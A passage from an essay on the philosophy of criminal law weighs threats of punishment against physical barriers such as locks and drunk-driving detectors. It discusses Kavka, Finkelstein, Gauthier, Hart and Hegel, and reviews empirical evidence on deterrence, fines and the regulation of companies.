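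This conflicts with what Kavka calls the wrongful intentions principle, which says that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. A man who plans a murder and gives up only because his victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as a murderer. A conditional intention seems no better. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult deserves no credit if the neighbour happens to stay polite. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but doesn't count this as one of them.

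Kavka doubts that the principle applies to deterrent intentions. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it works, the threatened act never happens. The angry man wants to kill his neighbour, whereas the country may have no wish to retaliate. Kavka defends such intentions only when they would probably prevent a disaster and the threatened harm is at most roughly equal to that disaster.

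In criminal law, the principle would limit threats to penalties the state could justify on other grounds. Suppose a shoplifter deserves a week in jail, nothing else would justify keeping him longer, and only the prospect of a year would deter him. The state could not threaten him with a year, even if the threat would work so well that nobody ever went to jail. Kavka's exception wouldn't apply, because shoplifting is not a disaster.

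His other paradoxes concern the person who makes the threat. A rational and good person can't sincerely intend to do something if he sees that he would have conclusive reason not to do it. To protect his country, he would have to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that made him care more about revenge than about innocent people. Or he could hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine. A legislature does something similar when it sets a mandatory minimum sentence, which the judge must impose even if she thinks it pointless in the case before her. This makes the threat more believable, but somebody still has to justify the sentence.

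Bluffing would avoid the problem, and Kavka concedes that it is usually a promising option, but Finkelstein argues that a state can't bluff for long. She also argues, more abstractly, that if bluffing were rational, an equally rational opponent would know this and believe no threats at all. That seems too quick, since a good poker player bluffs some of the time and her opponents can't tell when. Finkelstein's practical argument is better, because courts pass sentences in public and a burglar can ask his lawyer what other burglars got.

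### The suspect who runs away

Finkelstein distinguishes practices that make a wrongful act impossible from practices that use a threat to dissuade people from it. She calls the second kind "preemptive" when stopping the act would not by itself justify inflicting the threatened harm, but making the threat is legitimate and carrying it out may become permissible once it has failed. Her main example is shooting fleeing suspects. She also cites the rule that an owner must ask for his stolen property back before he uses force to recover it.

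The US Supreme Court narrowed the rule on fleeing suspects in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). In 1974, a Memphis police officer answering a call about a prowler shot an apparently unarmed suspect to stop him from escaping. According to the Court's syllabus, Tennessee law allowed an officer who had given notice of an arrest to use "all the necessary means" if the suspect fled. The Court held that an officer may use deadly force only if nothing less would prevent the escape and he has probable cause to think there is a real danger that the suspect will kill or badly injure someone. He must also give a warning "where feasible".

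Finkelstein's view that the Court's rule still has the structure of a threat is doubtful, because the Court lets an officer shoot without warning if there is no time to give one. In those cases a threat can't be what makes the shot permissible. The Court seems to treat the shot as outright prevention, allowed because the suspect may kill or badly injure someone if he gets away. Tennessee's old law fits her description better, since it required notice but no evidence of danger.

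Finkelstein's problem doesn't depend on this example. Imprisoning a burglar can't stop the burglary he has already committed, so if the threat was made to stop it, the judge needs another reason to imprison him. Finkelstein accuses Quinn and Alexander of using automatic devices to avoid this difficulty. Someone who installs such a device decides once, in advance, and can defend that decision by the crimes the device is likely to prevent, whereas an officer or a judge decides again after the threat has failed. Finkelstein therefore assumes that carrying out a threat is always a separate choice from making it. Otherwise, she says, making almost any threat against wrongdoing would justify carrying it out, including a threat to machine-gun trespassers on a courthouse lawn.

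Finkelstein also rules out bluffing, so on her view a state may make only threats that it could justify carrying out. The wrongful intentions principle leads to a similar limit, but it requires a justification independent of the threat, while Finkelstein looks for one that comes from the threat itself.

### Treating the threat and the penalty as one plan

She finds it in David Gauthier's theory of when it is rational to keep one's word. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first will retire to Florida after the harvest and doesn't care what his neighbour thinks of him. He needs her help this week, and she will give it only if he sincerely assures her that he will help next week. But helping her then will take time and gain him nothing. A farmer who always chose the most profitable next step would therefore break his word, and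 since she can foresee this, she wouldn't help him.

Gauthier argues that the farmer should judge whole courses of action. Giving the assurance and honouring it is better for him than harvesting alone, so he has good reason to honour it.

Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour keeps doing her part, and she stops anyway. If he now lets the lane decay, he will be worse off than if he had never threatened her. Gauthier concludes that a rational person normally wouldn't carry out a threat after it had failed, and so couldn't sincerely make it. He admits that this reasoning undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

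Gauthier tries to defend some threats by treating them as part of a general policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion but gain from the policy overall. No such policy could include a threat that would ruin the person who carried it out, since that loss would exceed everything the policy had gained. Finkelstein reports that Gauthier later gave up this argument because someone starting a policy of threats has no guarantee of ever benefiting from it. She accepts that someone already benefiting from such a policy can rationally continue it, which is closer to the position of a state with working courts.

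Finkelstein's own solution is to count an increased chance of success as a benefit in itself. Suppose a farmer's field is twice the size of his neighbour's, so she offers him only a 50 per cent chance of her help in return for his. Finkelstein argues that if he loses the coin toss, he should still help her, because he received the chance he bargained for. Someone whose threat has failed likewise received an increased chance of deterring the other person.

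Finkelstein illustrates the resulting test with blackmail. Abigail threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for a job that Abigail wants. Deterring him is worth $1,000 to Abigail, but telling his wife would cost her $300, because the affair is with her. The threat cuts the chance that he will apply from 80 to 60 per cent, which is worth $200. When Abigail makes the threat, she has a 60 per cent chance of having to pay $300, an expected cost of $180, so the threat seems worthwhile. But if Burt applies, she has to pay the full $300. Finkelstein compares the $200 benefit with that full cost and concludes that it is not rational to carry out the threat, and therefore not rational to make it.

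The moral version works the same way. The increased chance of preventing a wrong must outweigh the full moral cost of the harm, without any discount for the chance that the state will never have to inflict it. This test would permit far fewer punishments than an economist's calculation. In the earlier example, a law deters 900 of 1,000 would-be offenders and sends 50 of the others to prison for a year. If the state counts only the expected cost of punishment, the law is worthwhile if each crime does more than about one-eighteenth as much harm as a year in prison. On Finkelstein's test, each crime must do more than 1.1 times as much harm as a year in prison. She admits that nobody can measure moral costs this precisely.

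### If Gauthier is wrong

Finkelstein doesn't defend Gauthier's theory of assurances. She says that her account won't appeal to anyone who rejects the theory, and that her coin-toss example might even give people a reason to reject it. If the farmer who lost the toss has no reason to help, perhaps the farmer who received help has no reason to return it either.

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) attacks Gauthier's theory with a story about two men on a desert island. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. An early version of Gauthier's theory implied that the other man should refuse and die, because it had been rational for him to become someone who ignores threats.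 Gauthier revised the theory in response, but Parfit thinks the revisions fail too. He holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

The comparison with assurances is also weak as a moral argument. The farmer who breaks his word wrongs his neighbour, who relied on it. If he does owe her help after losing the toss, the most likely reason is that they made a fair bargain. A convicted burglar made no such bargain and would willingly release the judge from her threat.

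Without Gauthier's theory, Finkelstein loses her argument that the threat can help justify the harm. Her objection to the automatic devices survives, because it depends only on officials choosing twice. Her demand that the state justify violence to the person who suffers it also survives. The state would then have to justify each penalty on other grounds or stop threatening it.

She doubts that the theory covers ordinary punishment, even if it is right. She suggests that people might agree to some threats because everyone gains from them, just as a customer and a painter might both want a contract with a heavy penalty for finishing late. But she asks whether mutual advantage is enough to justify violence, and says that independent principles of retribution seem most essential to punishment.

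### Judging the threat and the penalty separately

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, accepts Kavka's first paradox. He argues that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. An officer who forms the intention to launch a pointless nuclear massacre may be protecting his country in the best way possible while also being ready to do something monstrous, and Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on him.

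On this view, a legislature could be right to pass a harsh law even if a judge would be wrong to apply it. But if judges regularly refused to apply it, offenders would find out and the threat would stop working. For that reason, Finkelstein sets Lewis's suggestion aside when she discusses public practices.

However, Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander could not know that retaliation would be useless, since it might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Lewis thinks the commander should intend to retaliate only if it would be right, and that this would frighten the enemy enough to deter an attack.

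Lewis also notes that the paradox doesn't arise if carrying out the threat serves a real purpose, such as protecting a reputation staked on it. Most criminal punishment seems to serve such a purpose. A judge who jails a burglar helps keep the law's threat believable to other burglars. But that brings back the Kantian objection. Finkelstein rejects this kind of justification, while economists accept it.

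### Threatening only what is deserved

A retributivist can avoid the paradox by threatening offenders only with what they deserve. If a burglar deserves a year in prison, the judge has the same reason to impose it whether or not the threat deterred anyone else. The state then never has to intend a punishment it would be wrong to carry out. A theory that doesn't appeal to desert can also avoid the paradox if it justifies the penalty independently, as Farrell tries to do by extending the grounds for self-defence.

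This solution requires the state to give up some threats that would work. If burglars deserve only one year in prison but a two-year sentence would prevent many more burglaries, the state has to accept the extra burglaries or prevent them in some other way. The state also has to work out what people deserve, and the solution is no use to anyone who thinks nobody deserves to suffer.

If a threat of punishment fails to stop a thief, the state must decide whether to imprison him. A failed barrier, such as a lock, doesn't usually raise this problem, because its failure gives nobody a reason to hurt the thief. So if carrying out a threat needs its own justification, threats of punishment carry a burden that harmless barriers do not. For a retributivist, a fair trial and a deserved sentence can meet that burden. For someone who judges the policy as a whole, there is no separate burden, because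 that judgment already includes the expected harm of punishment.

The argument is weaker for barriers that do harm. A drunk-driving detector doesn't require a judge to punish anyone, but it strands sober drivers who have done nothing wrong, while a court at least tries to harm only the guilty. Most barriers are also backed by a threat, so a state that installs one may have fewer sentences to justify, but it still has to justify those it imposes.

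## Whether the ability to break the law is worth protecting

A barrier that works leaves nobody to punish, so the state never has to decide whether to carry out a threat that has failed. But it also takes away people's ability to break the law and accept the consequences, which a threat of punishment leaves intact. This ability is an odd thing to value, since criminal law is meant to keep people from using it. Rich explains that American courts recognise no right to commit crime, and that someone who complained that a device had kept her from offending would almost certainly lose. Any case for protecting the ability therefore has to be moral or political.

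### Hart's choosing system

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart asks why criminal courts excuse people who acted by accident, by mistake or under duress. Bentham's answer was that a threat can't influence such people, so punishing them causes suffering for nothing. Hart replies that a law that accepted no excuses might deter the people who now break the law hoping to fake one. Most people would still want to keep excuses, which suggests that they care about more than deterrence.

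Hart thinks people value the law as a "choosing system". It lets them find out roughly what punishment an offence carries and gives them a reason to obey, but leaves the choice to them. He compares it to the law of wills and contracts, which lets people decide what will happen later and plan around it. Courts won't enforce a contract signed at gunpoint because it doesn't reflect a real choice. Excuses in criminal law also protect choice. Without them, a man who stumbled into a stranger on the stairs could go to jail for assault, and deciding to obey the law would no longer keep him out of prison.

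Hart accepts that most people obey the law without weighing a crime against its penalty, and that the penalty mainly serves to assure them that a lawless minority will have to obey too. But he thinks it still matters that anyone could stop and consider whether to obey or accept the penalty.

Hart's argument for the choosing system is a weaker argument against barriers than it seems. He contrasts that system with strict liability, which punishes people regardless of excuses, and with hypnosis, propaganda and conditioning, but not with locks, and a lock meets his own standards fairly well. A driver whose car can't exceed the speed limit can be sure she will never get a speeding fine, however carelessly she reads the signs. She loses one option, speeding, which was already illegal.

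Barriers do worse than threats when the law is bad. Hart mentions Nazi Germany, Soviet Russia and South Africa, then under apartheid, and says people might be thankful that repressive laws at least punish only those who knowingly broke them and got some satisfaction from it. A reader threatened with punishment can still decide that a banned book is worth the risk, whereas a perfect barrier would keep the book from her.

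### Hegel's objection to threats

Hart thinks a system of threats can respect people as choosers, but the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought threats do the opposite. In *Philosophy of Right*, he criticises the jurist Feuerbach, who held that the state may punish a criminal who knew about the threat because he offended anyway. Hegel asks what justified the threat, which is meant to coerce people with the prospect of harm, and he compares it to "the act of a man who lifts his stick to a dog". He adds that it may provoke someone into breaking the law just to show that he is free.

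So leaving people a choice isn't enough to justify a threat, since a robber who demands your money or your life also leaves you a choice. But Hegel's objection to threats doesn't justify prevention either. He says that punishment honours a criminal as a rational being only if it is based on what he did, and not if it treats him as a harmful animal to be made harmless. That seems to count against confining people because they are dangerous. A lock is easier to defend on Hegel's principles, because he allows force that cancels someone else's wrongful force, and a lock resists only people who try to get in.

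The comparison with a dog doesn't fit most criminal laws, because people, unlike dogs, can ask whether a rule is reasonable and campaign to change it. But the comparison fits better as the penalty grows. If blocking a road for an hour carries a $200 fine, a protester can reasonably decide to block the road and pay. If it carries 20 years in prison, hardly anyone will do it, and the protester has almost no real choice. Anyone who values the ability to break the law therefore has a reason to oppose very severe penalties as well as barriers.

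### Credit for obeying

In *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling*, the legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword discuss "technological management", their term for barriers built into products, places or automatic processes. One of their examples is a supermarket trolley that locks if someone tries to take it off the premises.

They argue that people lose different things depending on why they would have obeyed an ordinary rule. In the trolley example, a considerate shopper loses the chance to show that she leaves the trolley behind out of decency. She may also stop thinking of leaving it as a duty, which they consider the more serious loss. Someone who would have obeyed only to avoid a fine loses very little. The lock stops someone who would have stolen the trolley, as intended, but nobody learns that he needed to be told why stealing is wrong.

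They also describe the philosopher Shannon Vallor's example of an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that the citizens hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they can't explain why their behaviour is good. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that such people aren't really moral beings. That may be right, but it's because the Athenians don't understand the rules, and a barrier needn't cause that. People who have never had access to nerve gas can still know why it would be wrong to release it.

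Threats of punishment also make it unclear who deserves moral credit. If shoplifters go to prison, an onlooker can't tell whether a customer pays out of honesty or fear. A state that cared mainly about letting people show their virtue would have to drop the penalties as well, and it would leave future victims to suffer the harm. Beyleveld and Brownsword acknowledge that, for an innocent victim, reasoning with the offender after the crime may come too late.

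### Freedom to intend and freedom to succeed

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu imagine a much more intrusive device, the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts, and when someone is about to form an intention to do something gravely immoral, such as murder, it changes his mind. It does not prevent petty lies and other small wrongs.

The example belongs to a dispute with the philosopher John Harris about whether to improve people's morals by biomedical means. Harris objected that virtue requires the "freedom to fall", a phrase he borrowed from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who never thinks of murdering anyone would be as free as before and deserve as much credit, because the machine would never interfere with her. The would-be murderer would lose some freedom, but they think preventing the murder is worth that loss.

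Whoever is right about the God Machine, most barriers are less drastic. Suppose a man points a gun at his rival and pulls the trigger, but his wife has secretly removed the bullets. He was free to intend and attempt the murder, and he is morally no better for having failed. Another man who decided not to fire the same gun would deserve credit for his decision, though he couldn't have killed anyone either. Because the wife took away only the freedom to succeed, while the God Machine takes away the freedom to intend, Harris's objection is much stronger against the machine than against an unloaded gun or a locked door.

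Drugs come closer to the God Machine than locks do. Rich mentions that a government could in theory put a drug in the water supply to suppress criminal urges, and he expects people would find such compulsory drugs extremely intrusive. A barrier that everyone knows about may also affect intentions, since few people plan a crime they know they can't commit. But most people already lack the skill to forge a passport, and nobody thinks this makes them less virtuous.

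### Emergencies

Sometimes breaking the law is the right thing to do. Rich mentions a captain who enters an embargoed port to escape a storm. If the port relies on a threat of punishment, the captain can bring his ship in and explain himself later. The prosecutor may decide not to charge him. If she does charge him, he can argue that he broke the law to avoid a greater harm, which lawyers call the necessity defence. If the port has a chain across its entrance, he has to persuade someone to lower it during the storm.

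An alarmed fire door allows for emergencies while discouraging abuse. Anyone can push it open, but the alarm sounds, and someone who opened it as a joke can be punished. In effect, the door is a barrier that becomes a threat of punishment when someone claims an emergency. This works well if a false claim does little damage. It would be a terrible way to guard a stock of smallpox virus, because one false claim could kill many people, and it is hard to imagine a real emergency that would require a member of the public to open the vault.

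### Civil disobedience

Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955. Beyleveld and Brownsword quote the writer Evgeny Morozov, who argues that she had the opportunity only because the bus company's system was inefficient. The driver couldn't predict how many white passengers would get on, so he adjusted the sections as the bus filled up, and Parks found herself in a seat that had just become white-only. A bus with sensors and facial recognition might have kept her off, or assigned her a seat that nobody would later ask her to leave, so she would have had no order to refuse.

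Several unjust American laws came to an end after people broke them. Rich's examples include Mildred and Richard Loving, whose convictions led the Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and two men whose convictions led to the end of Texas's ban on private homosexual conduct. He adds that breaking the law can be part of a protest's message, as when opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards.

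People can also change a law without breaking it. Same-sex couples couldn't marry in defiance of the law, because a legal marriage needs the state's recognition. They won the right to marry throughout the United States in 2015 by suing officials who had refused to recognise their marriages or give them licences. But a lawsuit can take years and attract less attention than a sit-in, and it helps only if judges are open to the argument.

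Leaving room for disobedience also helps people with bad causes. If civil rights activists can sit down at a segregated lunch counter, segregationists can block the entrance to a school that has just admitted black pupils. When the law relies on the threat of punishment, courts and the public can at least consider what each group did and why, whereas a physical barrier would stop both groups before anyone had heard them.

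Beyleveld and Brownsword see no general reason to treat technological management as a last resort. But they say it probably should be one if people can reasonably doubt that the rule protects anything important, because conscientious objectors would otherwise have no way to act on their objection. This test is hard to apply in advance, since the people who enforced segregation had few doubts about it.

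### Minor offences and public argument

Many people want a "sporting chance" of getting away with minor offences. Rich notes complaints that speed traps and red-light cameras are unfair because they catch too many drivers, and some American jurisdictions have banned them. Some of these complaints are about punishment. Drivers say that nobody can always obey every traffic law, and that towns use cameras to raise money. A device that kept cars below the speed limit would neither punish drivers nor raise money.

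Another complaint does apply to barriers, which is that they can remove the leeway that lax enforcement allows. People often put up with a petty or overbroad law because they don't expect the police to enforce it fully. Repealing such a law would be better than relying on lax enforcement, especially since a police officer may give one driver a warning and another a ticket. But legislatures are slow to repeal laws, and some leeway reduces the harm in the meantime.

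Rich's worry that barriers keep bad laws out of public debate doesn't fit one of his own examples. In the 1970s, NHTSA briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented people from driving without a seat belt on. Drivers accused the government of acting like Big Brother, and Congress forbade the agency to require the device. A small, rarely imposed fine would probably have caused much less opposition. Rich's worry is more convincing about barriers that people don't notice, such as a filter that removes web pages from search results.

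### Murder, protest and companies

Almost none of these reasons apply to murder. Nobody needs the chance to murder in order to be good, and no reform movement depends on it. If a device could stop every murder and nothing else, losing the ability to murder would be no objection to it. A real device would probably stop other things too. A gun that couldn't fire at people, for example, would be useless to a woman defending herself against a man trying to kill her, but the objection then would be that the device blocks lawful self-defence.

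The reasons for protecting the ability to break the law are strongest for protest. A government that made it physically impossible to march without a permit would silence people who might object to the permit law itself, so it would need a far stronger justification than a government that threatened marchers with a modest fine. Much the same applies to rules that many people reasonably dispute, such as some drug laws. Speeding falls in between, because few people dispute the need for speed limits but drivers do have emergencies. A speed limiter with an override that records each use might therefore be reasonable.

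A company has a much weaker interest than a person in being able to break the law. It has no conscience of its own, although its managers and employees do, and a large company can often afford to challenge a rule in court without breaking it first. It does need to plan, but a clear barrier can make planning easier. When a company's disobedience is worth protecting, it is usually because the disobedience benefits other people. For instance, a newspaper that defies a secrecy law may tell its readers something they ought to know.

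Rich gives another possible reason, which is that innovation sometimes comes from conduct that may or may not be legal. Sony sold home video recorders for years while film studios argued that the machines helped people infringe copyright. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. If the government had required televisions to block recording from the start, viewers would have lost something that turned out to be lawful. This is a good reason to let companies try things when the law is unsettled and they could pay for any harm they cause, but it doesn't give them an interest in being able to break a clear rule against something dangerous.

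## How well threats and barriers work in practice

A threat that nobody heeds and a lock that anyone can get past are both hard to defend on any of the four views. Researchers have studied threats against ordinary criminals in some depth, but threats against companies much less thoroughly. Some of the most familiar barriers are on cars.

### Certainty and severity

*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a criminologist's review for economists, reported that studies of police presence consistently find deterrent effects, while lengthening already long prison sentences deters crime modestly at most. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), by two economists, calls the evidence for deterrence mixed. It found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. A later review from NSI (2024) ranks the certainty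 of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

Nagin's later *Deterrence*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, picks out five convincing studies of the threat of prison. One, by Helland and Tabarrok, examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony could mean 25 years or more. They compared people who had two strikes with people tried for a second strike but convicted of an offence that didn't count as one. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes, but the long sentences probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

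Three of the others found no deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun offenders with felony records to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult with juvenile arrests for homicide, and Richmond with similar cities, and saw no apparent benefit. Lee and McCrary looked in Florida crime records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when the adult courts take over, and found only a tiny, statistically insignificant one. Hjalmarsson found that young American men expected harsher treatment as adults, putting their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher. But she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing, so ignorance of the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

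In the fifth study, a randomized trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive for people to pay their overdue court fines. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, but lengthening a long one adds little deterrence.

The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). But punishment did matter in the fines trial, and as Nagin points out, certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. Someone may lose his job or his friends' respect just from being arrested, but the evidence doesn't show whether imprisoning more of the people arrested would deter others.

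These findings count against Becker's cheap combination of few arrests and enormous penalties, and they support Elzein's complaint about severe sentences. Nagin concludes that the case for very long sentences has to rest on retribution, so a retributivist can accept all the evidence and still favor them.

Prison might still prevent crime by confining people, but this benefit shrinks too as they age. Among prisoners released in 30 American states, the rate of rearrest for violent crime was 56 per cent lower for those aged 40 or over than for those aged 24 or under. For much of a long sentence, prison therefore confines someone who would have been committing fewer crimes anyway. Nagin and his colleagues found that, compared with punishments such as probation, prison leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it.

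### What police on the street do

Researchers can't easily learn how police affect crime by comparing cities, because cities with more crime may hire more police. The best evidence comes from sudden changes in policing unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force. Robberies rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half during terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell.

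In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomized experiment that roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots". Total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Braga reviewed nine evaluations of similar policing, and seven found significant reductions in crime.

Critics of such measures worry that offenders will move nearby, which criminologists call displacement. Braga found no evidence of much displacement to the immediate surroundings, and crime fell in some of those areas too. Displacement to the other side of the city would be harder to detect.

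Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence keeps people from attempting crimes, rather than by catching them later. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not improve the chance of catching offenders, probably because most people call well after the crime. This evidence complicates a simple defence of threats, because a police officer's presence is partly a threat of punishment and partly a means of outright prevention. An officer outside a shop makes arrest more likely, but she can also stop the robbery. Her success is therefore better evidence for having someone there beforehand than for announcing a penalty.

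### When a fine becomes a price

Certain punishment doesn't always deter people. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks of recording late arrivals, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Parents knew that the teacher would notice if they were late.

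Before the fine, the six centres had an average of 8 late arrivals per centre each week. The average rose to about 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine, and to nearly 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped the fine. In the comparison group, the average fell from 10 to about 9 and then to about 8 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't cover lateness, so a parent who was often late had to wonder whether the owner might eventually refuse to keep the child. The fine led parents to think that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. They tested this over a few weeks, found it was true, and still knew it after the fine ended. Another explanation, which the paper's title brings to mind, is that parents came to see the extra time as something they had bought and stopped feeling guilty. The price was reasonable,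 since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents were rarely more than half an hour late.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, put a similar situation to survey respondents. Fines deterred the respondents, who went back to their earlier behaviour when the fines ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines weakened social motives, and respondents' worries about the vague contract didn't change in the way the Haifa explanation predicts. The researchers caution that a survey isn't a field experiment. Parents answering questions about imagined lateness don't face the traffic or unfinished work that can make them late.

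A study of ten day-care centres in one part of one city supports few conclusions about fines in general. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. The risk seems greatest when a small fine replaces a vague but more serious threat.

### Penalties against companies

The evidence on companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, penalties and regulators affect corporate crime. Some used official records of violations, while others asked people what they would do in an imaginary case. Of the 25 average effects the reviewers could calculate, 16 pointed towards less crime, but only four of those were statistically significant.

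The table gives their main results for offending by companies, from studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. Correlations run from −1 to 1. Differences between groups are in standard deviations, which measure how much companies usually vary.

| What the companies faced | Studies | Measure | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
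| Laws | 5 | Difference | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 8 | Difference | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures together | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

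These figures don't show whether punishing companies helps or does harm, because the interval in the third row includes both a large benefit and serious harm. They also don't show whether inspections work, since one group of studies found a large benefit and a bigger group found none. Regulators may inspect the companies they already suspect, which would make inspections look less effective than they are.

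Combining several measures had the most consistent effect, but the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending. The same team reached a similar result in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies. They recommended consistent inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by a mixture of other measures. This seems a sensible bet but not much more than that, partly because of the quality of the studies.

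In the earlier review, studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence than those with stronger designs. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, by the criminologist Braithwaite (2016), praises the later analysis as diligent but notes that the available studies had limits for most of its tests.

Under Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", a regulator starts with persuasion and turns to harsher measures if a company won't cooperate. One reason to start gently is the risk of defiance, where people break a rule because they resent how the state enforces it. Simpson and colleagues suggest, as conjecture, that regulation might increase offending past some tipping point, but their averages are too uncertain to support this. Case studies do describe defiant companies, as well as others that practise "creative compliance", obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

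### Locks on cars

Ignition interlocks work on drivers who have already ignored the threat of punishment. NHTSA describes them as proven to prevent drunk driving among people with a previous conviction. Evaluations have generally found fewer repeat offences while the interlock is installed, but most of the advantage disappears once it is removed, as one would expect, because a barrier doesn't change how much the driver drinks. Even while it is installed, he can borrow a car without one.

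Barriers work better when offenders have no easy alternative, as steering-column locks show. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from the early 1970s, and thieves turned to older ones, which shifted some of the risk from owners of new cars to owners of old ones.

A barrier can also fail politically. Drivers had a daily reason to resent the seat-belt lock that Congress ended in the 1970s. Some got around it by sitting on the fastened belt, because the lock could detect a fastened buckle but not whether the belt was around anyone.

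### The drunk-driving detector's false alarms

The detector that Congress ordered for all new cars could fail in the same way. Carmakers and NHTSA have been working on breath and touch sensors since 2008, and some states have tried breath sensors in their own vehicles. But the agency told Congress that errors around the legal limit were still "unacceptably high" and that it knew of no technology whose makers claimed accuracy close to 99.9 per cent.

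Even that accuracy might be too low, because drunk trips are rare. If a detector caught every drunk driver but also wrongly stopped one sober trip in 1,000, then on NHTSA's figures it would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones a year. Nearly two-thirds of its stops would be mistakes. With an error rate of one sober trip in 10,000, that share would fall to about 15 per cent.

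The carmakers' trade association told regulators that an error rate of one in 10,000 could still stop thousands of sober drivers every day, The Independent reported. Based on NHTSA's count of trips, the number would be about 62,000 a day. Because the United States has well over 200 million drivers, a typical driver would lose a trip about once in ten years. Many people might accept that to prevent a large share of drunk-driving deaths. They would be less likely to accept an error rate of one in 1,000, which would stop a typical driver roughly once a year.

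Some of the detector's mistakes would do more harm than preventing a trip. If it acts after the car has started moving, stopping the car in a traffic lane could cause a crash. NHTSA is still studying what the car should do instead.

The law doesn't require a "kill switch" that would let the government control people's cars, although opponents have also called the detector that. Even the critical Blaze Media article explains that the law creates no remote control for the police. It is too early to promise "no sharing of data", as the head of a distillers' trade group did, according to The Independent, because NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it has to solve before it can propose a rule.

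Researchers at Virginia Tech told WSLS in July 2026 that technology for detecting impaired drivers was improving but not ready (*Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles*, 2026). One of them, Naomi Dunn, called the plan to have it in cars by 2027 "optimistic at best" and said that public trust was essential. A slower rollout might help to earn that trust. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to count features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, towards its top safety award by 2030. Carmakers could then offer detectors to buyers who want them, and regulators could learn how often the devices fail before requiring them.

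### What carries over to large companies

The policing evidence is encouraging for large companies, because they are easier to find than burglars and a regulator with only a few to watch could inspect them all regularly. But this holds only where inspectors can see the conduct, and corporate crimes often involve many people and several organizations over a long time. When Denmark lost its police, fraud changed less than robbery, which suggests that visible guards do less to prevent offences committed on paper.

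Boston's Operation Ceasefire may be a closer model. The police called youth gangs to meetings and told them that serious violence would lead to every available legal penalty against the whole gang. A regulator could just as easily meet the heads of a few companies and explain what would follow a violation. Nagin notes that evaluations of such programmes vary, and that early reports of striking success in one city were followed by much more modest estimates. Boston's police also threatened to prosecute gang members for unrelated offences such as drug dealing, a tactic that would be hard to defend in regulating companies.

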